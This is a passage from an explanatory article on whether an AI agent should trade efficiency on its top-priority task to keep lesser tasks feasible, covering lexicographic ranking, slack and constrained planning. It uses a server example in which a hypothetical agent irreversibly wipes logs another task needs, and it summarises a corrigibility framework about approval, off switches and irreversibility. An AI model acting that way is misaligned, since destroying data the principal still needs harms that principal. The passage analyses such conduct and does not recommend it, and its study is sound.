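# Should an AI agent give up efficiency on its top task to keep lesser tasks feasible?

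## The problem: several tasks, one principal, shared resources

An AI agent is a computer system, in software or in a robot, that chooses and carries out actions to complete tasks. Many agents have several tasks at once, and the tasks are rarely equally important. Often the agent can just do them in order of importance. Sometimes, however, the fastest or surest way to do the most important task makes a less important one impossible, while a slightly slower or riskier way would keep both possible. The agent then has to choose between a small loss on the more important task and a total loss on the less important one. Research on planning, scheduling and AI safety offers several conflicting rules for this choice.

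### Principal, priority, efficiency, feasibility

The *principal* is the person or organisation that assigns the tasks and may later change or cancel them. In Doom Debates' *AI corrigibility debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, AI safety researcher Max Harms borrows the word from economics to mean the human, or group of humans, in charge of an AI agent.

*Priority* is the principal's order of importance among the tasks. The *top task* comes first in that order, and the others are *lesser tasks*. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital case in which a patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. The robot attends to the patient in distress. The case is easy because hardly anyone would dispute the priority, and because the first patient can still have the water half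 an hour later.

An agent does a task more *efficiently* if it does it faster, with fewer resources or with a higher chance of success. A task is *feasible* if some plan has at least a stated probability of completing it from the current situation with the remaining resources. The nurse robot delays the glass of water, but that task remains feasible.

Slavkovik and colleagues make feasibility the first check on any request, ahead of safety, norms and efficiency. They would let a user override a refusal based on efficiency in an emergency, but never one based on feasibility, since a homeowner's order cannot put food in an empty refrigerator. An agent with several tasks may have emptied the refrigerator through its own earlier actions. If the principal later decides that the lesser task was the important one, the agent can often make up for a slow start, but it cannot do the task without a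 necessary ingredient.

### States, actions and the value of a plan

Planning researchers usually model such situations as Markov decision processes. A *state* describes everything relevant at a given moment, such as where files are and how much time and money remain. In each state the agent has a set of *actions*, and each action leads to one of several next states. The *transition probability* $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A *plan*, written $\pi$, specifies what to do in every situation that may arise, including after bad luck. Technical papers call it a policy or a strategy.

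*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) uses the example of an employee travelling to work. One plan is to go to the station and wait for the train, however late it runs. With probability 0.9 the train is on time and the journey takes 37 minutes. If it is late, it arrives within the next three minutes with probability 0.9. This plan therefore gets the employee to work within 40 minutes with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

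A plan has a separate value for each task. For a task that can only succeed or fail, the value $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that plan $\pi$, starting from state $s$, completes task $i$. Where time or money is the measure, the value is the expected total cost, which means the sum of the costs of all actions along the way, averaged over the possible courses of events. The *attainable value* of a task is the best that any plan could still reach from a given state:

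$$V_i^{*}(s) = \max_{\pi} V_i^{\pi}(s).$$

Task $i$ is feasible in state $s$ if $V_i^{*}(s) \ge p$, where $p$ is a stated probability. If $V_i^{*}(s) = 0$, no plan has any chance of reaching the task's goal from $s$, and $s$ is what *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) calls a dead end.

Kolobov and colleagues define dead ends for an agent with a single goal. An agent with several tasks has a separate set of dead ends for each, and a state that completes one task may be a dead end for another. The formula also takes the maximum over plans separately for each task, so two tasks can both count as feasible even when no single plan completes both.

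### Three kinds of conflict

Some tasks conflict only because their instructions contradict each other. In the running example of *Why should corrigible agents favor the present*, an essay on AI systems that remain open to correction, the principal tells an agent on Monday to buy apples every week and on Tuesday to buy oranges instead. The newer instruction normally overrides the older. Once the agent has worked out which instruction is in force, it has only one task left and doesn't have to consider sacrificing efficiency on one task for another.

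A different conflict arises when the principal wants both tasks done and they compete for time, money or some other resource. *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* (Winikoff, 2011) distinguishes reusable resources, such as a communication channel, from consumable ones, such as fuel. Two tasks that need the same channel can often take turns, but if two tasks together need more fuel than a Mars rover has, it can't complete both and should commit to only some of its goals.

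Even then, the agent may not have to give up a task. Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues (2012), in *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents*, describe a purchasing agent with 1,700 dollars that has to buy a laptop and a printer. It has settled on a Sony laptop, which may cost up to 1,700 dollars, and the printer costs between 300 and 500. The agent could drop one of the purchases, or it could switch to a Lenovo at no more than 1,000 dollars, which leaves enough for the printer. With a budget of 1,400 dollars, the Lenovo might have left too little for the printer, but a laptop from the web at no more than 800 would have left enough. Shapiro and colleagues prefer changing the means to dropping a goal, and they prefer the smallest change that works.

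Their framework counts goals without ranking them, and any laptop satisfies the goal of getting a laptop, so the agent loses nothing by switching to the cheaper model. A principal who cared far more about the laptop than the printer, and who had reasons for wanting the Sony, might see the switch as a loss on the top task for the sake of a lesser one.

In the remaining kind of conflict, a plan for one task destroys a condition that another task needs, even if resources are plentiful. Winikoff's rover must stay at a site until it has finished taking a sample, and driving off to the next site would spoil the experiment. Winikoff proposes suspending the goal of reaching the next site until the sample is complete. This works because waiting does little harm and the rover can drive to the next site afterwards. Suspension would no longer resolve the conflict if driving off would permanently ruin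 the sampling site and waiting would endanger a more important experiment elsewhere.

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) takes a similar list from earlier research: goals that cannot be achieved together in any order of actions, shortages of time or budget, and obligatory actions whose results contradict what a goal requires. Whether to give up efficiency on the top task is a question that arises when tasks compete for resources or when one task destroys conditions another needs. In both cases, the principal still wants all the tasks done, and the obstacle is how the agent carries them out.

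An agent can face a conflict between tasks even when the principal has ranked them. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling failures in agents built on large language models, lists "conflicting goal" among its failure types and defines it as a request with incompatible objectives and no clear order between them, such as a ticket that must be both cheap and fast. A ranking removes that ambiguity, but the agent still does not know how much of the more important task to give up for the less important one.

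### The server example

Suppose a company gives an agent two tasks for the same afternoon. Task A, the top task, is to move the company's records to a new server by 18:00. Task B, the lesser task, is to write a report that requires the logs on the old server. The agent has three plans. The figures are illustrative.

| Plan | Chance of success on A | Chance of success on B |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the old server at once | 0.99 | 0 |
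| Copy the logs first | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Write the report first | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Both relevant conflicts are present. Wiping the server destroys the logs, and writing the report first uses time that the migration may need. If these three plans are the only ones, the attainable value at the start of the afternoon is 0.99 for A and 0.95 for B, but no plan achieves both. Once the agent has wiped the server, the attainable value of B is zero. The trade-off is also very uneven. Moving from the first plan to the second lowers A by one percentage point and raises B by eighty, whereas moving from the second to the third lowers A by eight points and raises B by fifteen.

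Four families of rules cover most of the proposals for such a choice:

- Under *strict ranking*, B counts only between plans that tie on A, so the agent wipes the server, because 0.99 is more than 0.98.
- Under *ranking with slack*, the agent may lose a fixed amount on A for the sake of B, and with a slack of 0.02 it copies the logs.
- Under a *weighted rule*, the agent multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up; with weights of 10 for A and 1 for B the sums are 9.90, 10.60 and 9.95, and it copies the logs.
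- Under a *feasibility-preserving rule*, the agent takes the best plan for A among those that keep B feasible, and with a floor of 0.50 for B it copies the logs.

The agreement between the last three depends a good deal on the parameters chosen. With a slack of 0.10, all three plans are admissible, and the agent writes the report first because that is best for B. It also writes the report first with a floor of 0.90. With a weight of 100 on A, wiping the server has the highest weighted sum. Someone has to choose these numbers, because ranking A above B does not determine them.

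### Done by 18:00, or done as early as possible

The answer depends first on what success at task A means. Suppose instead that the agent is certain to finish the migration by 18:00 whether it wipes the server at once or copies the logs first. If A means "done by 18:00", both plans have a value of 1 on A. Even under strict ranking, the agent then compares them on task B, where copying the logs first has a value of 0.80 and wiping at once has a value of 0, so it copies the logs. This sacrifices nothing on the top task, because the principal didn't ask for the migration to finish any earlier.

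Now suppose that A means "done as early as possible", and that the migration ends at 15:00 if the agent wipes the server at once and at 15:20 if it copies the logs first. The two plans no longer tie, so under strict ranking the agent destroys the report's source material to save twenty minutes, even though nobody needs the new server for another three hours. A faster copy would not help, because even a one-second delay would decide the choice. Two plans with different steps will almost never finish at exactly the same time, so a lesser task ranked strictly below speed almost never affects the choice.

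The employee's best plan for getting to work depends on how even a single task is worded. If the aim is the shortest average journey, the car is best, at 33 minutes. If the aim is a 95% chance of arriving within 40 minutes, the car fails, because heavy traffic stretches the journey to 71 minutes one time in ten, and the employee should wait for the train. If an important meeting makes it essential to arrive within 60 minutes in every case, Randour and colleagues show that the fastest plan on average is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and take the bicycle. That plan never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37.

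Uncertain success further complicates "as early as possible". If a plan has any chance of never completing the task, its expected completion time is infinite, so averages cannot distinguish a plan that fails once in a hundred runs from one that fails twice. Kolobov and colleagues propose two solutions. The first adds a finite penalty for failure to the plan's other costs. For a traveller trying to reach a concert, a business jet would almost guarantee arriving in time, but a cheap flight with a risky connection is the better choice if only the price of the ticket is at stake. The second maximises the probability of success and compares expected costs only between plans that tie on it. They recommend this when failure means death, as on an ascent of Everest. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also counts the costs of failed attempts, up to the point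 where the target is out of reach. Even a single task can therefore have two objectives, completion and speed, which someone also has to rank or weigh.

Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that machines in general should put safe operation first, then the goals humans have set, then efficiency. Under this order, the agent would let the server migration take twenty minutes longer so that the report could still get done, even though the migration ranks above the report. Whether that is right depends on the company. If the old server is costing it money by the minute, speed is part of what it asked for. If it only needs the records in place for the evening shift, finishing at 15:00 is no better than finishing at 15:20.

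A deadline doesn't guarantee a tie either. In the original table, A already means "done by 18:00", and the plan that wipes the server still leads by 0.99 to 0.98. Under strict ranking, that 0.01 difference determines which plan is chosen, however valuable the report is.

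## Strict ranking: the top task always wins

Under strict ranking, a lesser task counts only when plans tie on every task above it. This is also called the *lexicographic* rule because a dictionary orders words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

An agent can apply the rule in rounds. It starts with the set $\Pi_0$ of all available plans and keeps only those with the highest value on task 1. Among these it keeps only those with the highest value on task 2, and so on down the list:

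$$\Pi_i = \{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : V_i^{\pi} = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} V_i^{\pi'}\}.$$

Once the agent rules out a plan in one round, it can't reconsider that plan in a later round. In the server example, only wiping the server survives the first round, so the agent never looks at the figures for the report. Across a hundred such afternoons, wiping at once would save about one migration and lose about eighty reports. The agent would make the same choice if ten reports depended on the logs instead of one.

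When a plan involves many successive decisions, the agent can't list every plan and has to work through states instead. The procedure in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) first computes the best attainable result on the first objective from every state. It then removes each action that falls short of that result by more than a small tolerance, and optimises the second objective over the remaining actions.

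### Continuity and ordered vectors

Strict ranking conflicts with the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Expected-utility theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by their probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that preferences fit this theory exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that any two options be comparable, and transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leave their order unchanged. The fourth axiom, *continuity*, requires that if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ at least as good as $r$, then some gamble with a chance $\alpha$ of $p$ and $1-\alpha$ of $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

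Let $p$ be the outcome in which the agent completes both the migration and the report, $q$ the migration alone, and $r$ a failed migration. Continuity requires some probability $\alpha$ such that the company would value a gamble with chance $\alpha$ of $p$ and chance $1 - \alpha$ of $r$ exactly as much as a certain $q$. Under strict ranking no such $\alpha$ exists, because the gamble is worse than $q$ for every $\alpha$ below 1, even 0.999999, and better than $q$ at $\alpha = 1$.

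Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that, without continuity, expected utility still represents preferences that satisfy the other three axioms, but each utility is an ordered list of numbers, and the lists are compared lexicographically. Strict ranking is therefore coherent, since it violates only continuity and an agent that follows it still maximises a form of expected utility.

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many numbers the list needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a condition under which one number is not enough and two are. They call it Safety First. It posits an outcome $o^{\dagger}$ so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes an option worse than every option without that chance. For all safe options $p$ and $q$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

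$$\varepsilon o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)p \prec q.$$

If the safe outcomes are not all equally good, this violates continuity in the same way as the server gamble, and no single reward number can represent the preferences. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough. A disaster has utility $(-1, 0)$ and a safe outcome has utility $(0, u)$, so the first entry of an option's expected utility is minus the probability of disaster. If the disaster is a failed migration, the first entries for the three server plans are −0.01, −0.02 and −0.10, so wiping the server wins whatever the second entries are. But Safety First makes all disasters equally bad, so a finished report would add no value after a failed migration. A company would probably still want the report, and Hausner's more general result allows for that preference.

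Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theory to sequences of decisions, assuming that past events don't affect preferences about future ones. They prove that, with suitable discounting of later results, a single plan is lexicographically best from every starting state and never has to choose at random. Maximising one objective under a fixed limit on another guarantees neither property. They concede that strict ranking suits only objectives that nobody is willing to trade off, which may be less common in practice.

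An infinite weight on the top task can't replace an ordered list, because infinity times 0.99 equals infinity times 0.90, and all three server plans would tie. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith gives the example of a doctor choosing among three medicines whose chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If a death counts as infinitely bad, the three medicines come out equal, but a lexicographic comparison picks the third.

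### Learning a strict ranking by trial and error

An agent rarely knows its chances of success in advance. In reinforcement learning, it estimates them by trial and error from numerical rewards. *LPPG-RL* (2025) explains that the usual methods for handling several rewards work poorly with strict priorities. Combining the rewards in a weighted sum requires expert knowledge and a lot of tuning. Another method finds all the efficient compromises and then searches them for the lexicographically best one, but this takes too much computation as the number of objectives grows.

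*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) builds the ranking into how the agent learns. For each reward $i$, one family of its algorithms estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, the total of that reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. To choose an action, the agent discards every action whose $Q_1$ is more than a tolerance $\tau$ below the best. From the rest, it discards those whose $Q_2$ is more than $\tau$ below the best remaining, and so on. It occasionally takes a random action to keep learning. In one version, when the agent updates its estimate for the second reward, it considers only future actions that are good enough on the first. Otherwise the estimate would include rewards from plans the agent will never follow.

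The other family adjusts the plan directly. It improves both objectives, the second more slowly than the first. A penalty keeps the first objective from falling much below the level it has reached.

For the first family, Skalse and colleagues prove convergence to a lexicographic optimum under several conditions, including that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that $\tau$ is smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions. Nobody can generally know that gap beforehand. The condition on $\tau$ makes more sense if it applies only to actions whose values differ, because read literally it excludes exact ties, and without ties the lower rewards would never matter. For an arbitrary $\tau$, the loss on the first reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. With $\tau = 0.01$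 and $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing about a probability of success.

The experiments compared these algorithms with others designed for safety constraints, in three simulated environments. The lexicographic algorithms had to minimise a safety cost first and maximise reward second. In the first environment, the agent balances a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region. The lexicographic algorithms all learned fairly safe behaviour there, and one collected about as much reward as standard algorithms without a safety constraint.

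In the second, the agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and at each step it has a 0.1 chance of moving in a random direction. One lexicographic algorithm was the safest of all but got no reward. Two others were about as safe as most of their competitors and collected the most reward. When almost every move carries some risk, the safest plan may well be never to approach the goal, so the safest algorithm may have got no reward because it put safety first as designed, rather than because it failed to learn.

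The third environment was a road junction with dense traffic. All the algorithms crashed about as often as a random driver, but they still increased their reward for reaching the destination. The lesser objective influenced the learners because they couldn't find a way to do better on the top one, avoiding crashes.

### The argument from risk

Philosophers have long debated moral rules that take absolute priority over other considerations, and the main objection to such rules applies to ranked tasks as well. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider a skier who is about to kill ten people by setting off an avalanche. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. A rule that absolutely forbids killing the innocent doesn't say how likely innocence has to be before the rule applies. Huemer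 (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory on which some reasons outweigh any quantity of others. For an agent with ranked tasks, the argument runs as follows:

1. Under strict ranking, any difference in the top task's chance of success outweighs everything the lesser tasks could gain.
2. Almost anything the agent does for a lesser task changes that chance a little, because it takes time, uses a shared resource or adds a step that can go wrong.
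3. Such small effects almost never cancel out exactly.
4. Therefore the lesser tasks almost never affect the choice, and the agent behaves as if it had only the top task.

The first premise restates the rule, but the other two depend on the circumstances. They are false when the top task is already finished or hopeless, when the tasks share no resources, or when the measure of success is coarse enough to produce ties. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their theory with a grid in which some squares carry a 0.1 chance of disaster. From one starting square, two routes are equally safe, so the agent takes the more rewarding one. Such ties are common in examples with round numbers but much rarer for an agent that estimates the odds of a server migration succeeding to several decimal places.

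Huemer sees three ways to apply an absolute priority to uncertain cases. The first is to apply it whenever there is any chance of affecting the higher good, but then the lesser goods never count. Someone who gave artistic masterpieces absolute priority over relieving poverty would have to give every donation to art schools, since nearly any student has some chance of producing a masterpiece. The second is to apply it only when the effect is certain, but then it never applies, because no donation is certain to produce a masterpiece. The third is to apply it only when the probability passes a threshold between 0 and 1.

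### Thresholds, whole plans and bounded values

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) defends absolute priorities with a threshold of this sort. The decision-maker uses ordered lists of utilities but ignores any outcome whose probability is too low to matter. In the server example, the three plans have a 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10 chance of failing at A, the migration. With a threshold of 0.03, the agent treats both wiping the server and copying the logs as certain to succeed at A, so it copies the logs for the sake of B. With a threshold of 0.015, it ignores only the 0.01 risk from wiping, so it wipes the server and the report is lost again. A threshold applies to the risk itself, whereas slack limits how much worse a plan may be than the best one, so a threshold of 0.03 would make no difference if every plan had a 0.40 chance of failing at A.

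Martin Smith accepts thresholds but wants the decision-maker to keep the ignored risks on record, because new evidence can make them relevant. Suppose an agent ignores outcomes with a probability below 0.001, and an action has three possible outcomes with probabilities 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001. The agent ignores the third outcome. If it then learns that the first will not happen, the probability of the third rises to 0.01. The agent now has to take the third outcome into account, which it could not do if it had deleted that outcome from its model.

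He also warns that thresholds can make the method unstable, partly because the result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. If the 0.02 chance of failure after copying the logs comes from 200 different faults with a chance of 0.0001 each, every fault falls below a threshold of 0.001, and the agent treats the whole risk as zero. He proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones.

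Huemer objects that small risks add up. Suppose the agent receives fifty extra jobs during the migration, and each carries an independent 1% risk of ruining it. Each job's risk is below a threshold of 0.03, but together the jobs reduce the chance of a successful migration to about $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ of what it was. The threshold permits each job whether or not the agent does the others, but it doesn't permit doing all fifty. Huemer considers this a contradiction in any theory with a threshold.

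Huemer argues that the natural reply, applying the threshold to whole sequences of acts, would forbid almost any system of criminal justice. Even if a court convicts only when the risk of error is a thousandth of the threshold, the combined risk over millions of trials will exceed it. If each juror counts only the risks from their own past verdicts, the standard of proof depends on who sits on the jury.

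This reply works better for an agent with an assigned job than for a court. The migration has a deadline, and each plan in the server table covers the whole afternoon, so the agent can have one risk budget for the afternoon. Huemer's difficulty returns when an agent works for years, or when a thousand copies serve the same company, because someone then has to decide which acts share a budget. And under strict ranking without a threshold, the agent still wipes the server even when it compares whole plans.

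In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) answer the objection within ordinary expected-utility theory. In Martin Smith's illustration of this approach, one person's headache has a value of −1, two people's headaches −1.5, three people's −1.75, and so on towards a limit of −2, while a death has a value of −2. No number of headaches is then as bad as a death, but a tiny risk of death can be worth taking to cure a headache. A principal could cap the combined value of all lesser tasks below the value of the top task in the same way. Each further task would then count for less than the one before, which Smith finds hard to accept where the tasks benefit different people, though it may be reasonable for a company's reports.

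### Errors in the estimates

Strict ranking also requires more precision than an agent is likely to have. If the agent underestimates the first server plan's chance of achieving A by 0.02, it compares 0.97 with 0.98 and copies the logs. An error the company would hardly notice has then raised the chance of getting a report from 0 to 0.80. The opposite error is worse. If the actual probability that wiping the server succeeds is 0.97 and the agent overestimates it by 0.02, the agent makes the report impossible and also chooses the worse plan for the migration.

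The agent could reduce such errors by collecting more data. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) studies how a learner can find the lexicographically best of several options by trying them repeatedly. For the server, it takes about 1,200 independent runs of each plan for the difference between success rates of 0.99 and 0.98 to reach twice its standard error, but a company usually migrates a given set of records only once.

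Skalse and colleagues note that rounding helps, and suggest storing values at low precision so that the rounding error acts as a tolerance. With values rounded to one decimal place, wiping the server and copying the logs both have a value of 1.0 on A, so the agent copies the logs, but at two decimal places it wipes the server. The number of decimal places therefore implicitly sets how much of task A the report is worth, which ranking with slack sets explicitly.

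### What strict ranking does well

Strict ranking is easy to audit. To check the agent's choice in the server example, an auditor needs only the three estimates for the migration, unless two of them tie. Because there are no weights, people don't have to agree on how many reports equal a migration, and nobody can quietly adjust a weight to get a preferred result. Skalse and colleagues add that the principal needn't know in advance how much safety is attainable. A fixed safety limit might prove impossible to meet or needlessly lax, whereas a lexicographic agent aims to be as safe as it can.

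Strict ranking also prevents many small tasks from outweighing a vital one. If a nurse robot valued treating one cardiac arrest as much as serving a thousand glasses of water, it would let a patient die to serve 1,001 thirsty ones. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, a shortcut to a target crosses a dangerous area. An agent that adds a penalty for danger to the length of the path takes the shortcut, while a lexicographic agent goes around, which is plainly right if the danger is death and the detour takes a minute.

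These advantages matter most when the agent can be certain of satisfying the top objective. Huemer discusses a version of this idea in ethics, that an absolute ban on *intending* harm might escape the problem of risk because people can perhaps be sure of their own intentions. He doubts that they can be, and he points out that the ban still needs a threshold for how likely it must be that a victim is innocent. An agent is in a better position if the ban concerns a specific command, because it can be nearly certain whether it is about to send a deletion command without approval, though not whether the migration will succeed.

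### Safety first, task reward last

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a ranking to keep an agent *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. The agent has five separate utility terms that reward, in order of priority, waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects on other possible goals, and doing the assigned task.

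Nayebi implements the ranking as a sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$ with large enough gaps between the weights. The task term can range only between $-B$ and $B$, and the weights must satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \quad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \quad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

in addition to decreasing from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. Here $|c_{\min}|$ is the size of the irreversibility penalty that no task reward may outweigh. With $B = 1$ and $|c_{\min}| = 0.5$, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are sufficient. To rule out penalties as small as 0.001, the fourth weight would have to be more than 2,000 times the fifth.

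The first theorem covers a single round in which the agent can act immediately, propose an action and wait, or shut itself down. Under this theorem, the best plan always waits for approval when it can, leaves the off switch working, contains no false messages, minimises irreversible impact, and only then maximises task reward. The second theorem allows for errors in the learned utility terms and in the agent's planning, and bounds the probability of a violation by a constant times the combined error. For the weights above, the constant is 3.2, so a combined error of 0.01 allows a violation probability of at most 0.032.

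The third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves, but under very restrictive assumptions. The safety margins must exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. The smallest margin is below $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is above $4\alpha_4$, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is less than 1/9, which means the agent values a result less than a ninth as much if it comes one round later. Larger gaps between the weights can't remove this limit, because they also increase $B_{\max}$. The bound on violations also contains a factor that grows rapidly with the number of rounds. For $\gamma = 1/20$, this factor exceeds 500 billion after ten rounds, so the theorem guarantees very little about an agent that works for a whole afternoon.

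All three results also depend on the terms measuring what they are meant to. Nayebi notes that current measures of honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but that agents working for hours with software tools will need better data. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has altered will ever violate the conditions, but it is feasible to check a limited number of steps.

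Nayebi's ranking puts both the migration and the report in the task term, which comes last, so it doesn't rank one above the other. Under it, the agent would still propose a plan for the old server and wait for the company's answer. If the agent's measure of irreversible impact included goals that need the logs, it would also prefer copying the logs to wiping the server at once. So a strict ranking that puts reversibility above both tasks can protect the report, which would be lost if the agent strictly ranked A over B.

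## Ranking with slack: a limited sacrifice on the top task

Strict ranking gives up the whole report for one percentage point on the migration, because the report counts only in an exact tie. Slack widens the tie. The principal states the largest acceptable loss on the top task, $\delta_1$, and the agent keeps every plan whose result on that task is within $\delta_1$ of the best. Among these it picks the best plan for the next task. If there are further tasks, each round has its own slack:

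$$\Pi_i = \{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} V_i^{\pi'} - V_i^{\pi} \le \delta_i\}.$$

With every $\delta_i$ at zero, this is strict ranking again.

On the server, copying the logs loses 0.01 on task A and writing the report first loses 0.09, so the agent copies the logs with a slack of 0.02 and writes the report first with a slack of 0.10. With the larger slack, it gives up 0.08 more on task A to gain 0.15 more on task B. A company that ranks the migration first might well refuse that exchange, but the rule does not count losses within the slack.

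Slack also makes the agent's choice depend on plans it never carries out. With a slack of 0.085, the agent copies the logs. Suppose the company then tries to protect the logs by forbidding the agent to wipe the server immediately. The best remaining result on A is 0.98, so writing the report first loses only 0.08, which is within the slack, and becomes admissible. The agent switches to that plan, and the migration's chance of success falls from 0.98 to 0.90, even though the ban only removed a plan the agent wasn't going to use.

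### Pruning actions state by state

An agent that faces a long series of decisions can't compare whole plans one at a time, so Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib apply slack to single actions in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015). Their model, the lexicographic Markov decision process, extends the ordinary one by giving each objective its own reward and slack, and by letting the objectives' order of importance differ from state to state.

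Their algorithm starts with the first objective and ignores the rest. It gives each state a provisional value and then keeps improving these values. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible next states:

$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')].$$

The value of a state is the value of its best action. Once the numbers have almost stopped changing, the algorithm prunes the actions in each state, much as the learning algorithms of Skalse and colleagues do, with a limit $\eta_i$ for objective $i$:

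$$A_{i+1}(s) = \{a \in A_i(s) : \max_{a' \in A_i(s)} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a) \le \eta_i\}.$$

Only the surviving actions count when it computes the values for the next objective.

Wray and colleagues tested the algorithm on road maps from ten American cities. The car could drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles an hour, and the driver might become tired on the way. While the driver was attentive, the car minimised travel time, but a slack of ten seconds let it choose slower routes on which it could drive itself. Once the driver was tired, avoiding fatigue came first. In their Boston example, the car took a fairly direct route when the driver was attentive, and a longer one on which it drove itself when the driver was tired.

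### From the whole task to a single step

The principal's slack $\delta$ limits the loss over the whole task, but the pruning step needs a limit $\eta$ for each decision. In the worst case, the agent loses $\eta$ at every step, and the discounted losses $\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots$ add up to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, the same bound as for the tolerance in Skalse and colleagues' algorithms. Wray and colleagues therefore set $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$ and prove that the total loss never exceeds $\delta$ from any starting state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the agent may lose only 0.0002 per decision.

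This guarantee can rule out plans that the company would allow. Suppose the afternoon of the migration consists of twenty decisions and later results aren't discounted. An equal share of a 0.02 slack is 0.001 per decision. Copying the logs loses 0.01 in a single decision, so the agent rules it out and wipes the server, even though the whole plan would use only half of the slack. If the company raises the limit to 0.01 per decision to permit copying, twenty such losses could take the migration from 0.99 down to 0.79. A per-decision limit suits sacrifices spread evenly over a task, but preserving an option often takes one noticeable sacrifice, such as copying the logs before the wipe.

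Luis Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein examined this problem later in 2015. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), recount the result: plans that come from local slack can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan the overall slack permits. Pineda and his co-authors recast the task as a series of constrained problems. The agent first finds the best attainable result on A from the starting state $s_0$. It then solves

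$$\max_{\pi} V_2^{\pi}(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_1^{\pi}(s_0) \ge V_1^{*}(s_0) - \delta_1,$$

and it adds one more constraint for each further task. The slack is now global, because it limits the expected loss of the plan as a whole and lets the agent spend it wherever it does most good.

A computer can solve each of these problems as a linear program. The unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The result on any task is a sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a reward, so the slack adds a single linear inequality.

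### Coin tosses and averages

The best plan under a global slack may have to be randomised. In an example from Miura and colleagues, two roads lead to the goal. The upper road has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower road has a cost of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. With a slack of 0.3, an agent that can't randomise has to take the upper road. An agent that takes the lower road with probability 0.3 has an expected cost of 0.3 on the first objective, the most the slack allows, and reduces its expected cost on the second from 1 to 0.7.

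On the server, a slack of 0.05 would have the agent toss a fair coin to decide whether to copy the logs or write the report first. Its average chance of success would then be 0.94 on A and 0.875 on B. Few companies would be happy to learn that their records had been put at a 10% risk by a coin toss. Miura and colleagues accept that plans without chance are easier to interpret, but finding the best of them is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

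A limit on the average loss can also allow a heavy loss in rare circumstances. Suppose the old server develops a fault on one afternoon in ten. With a global slack of 0.10, the agent may abandon the migration on those afternoons, because that lowers the overall chance of success by at most 0.10. Local slack rules this out because it applies in every state the agent can reach. So a principal who worries about such losses has some reason to keep a local limit alongside the global one.

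Miura and colleagues compared the two forms in simulations. In one, a vehicle on a four-by-four grid had to rescue a survivor as quickly as possible and, secondarily, save fuel. Increasing the local slack made the results jump from one compromise to another, while increasing the global slack shifted the balance between time and fuel much more gradually. On three simulated racetracks the two forms gave similar results, though the results with local slack fluctuated more. Global slack takes more computation. For rescue problems on a five-by-five grid, the plain linear program had to cover tens of millions of states and solved none of the 30 random instances in any setting within an hour. A search that builds up only the relevant states solved between 17 and 28 of the 30, depending on the setting and the variant.

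### Good enough on A, then as much B as possible

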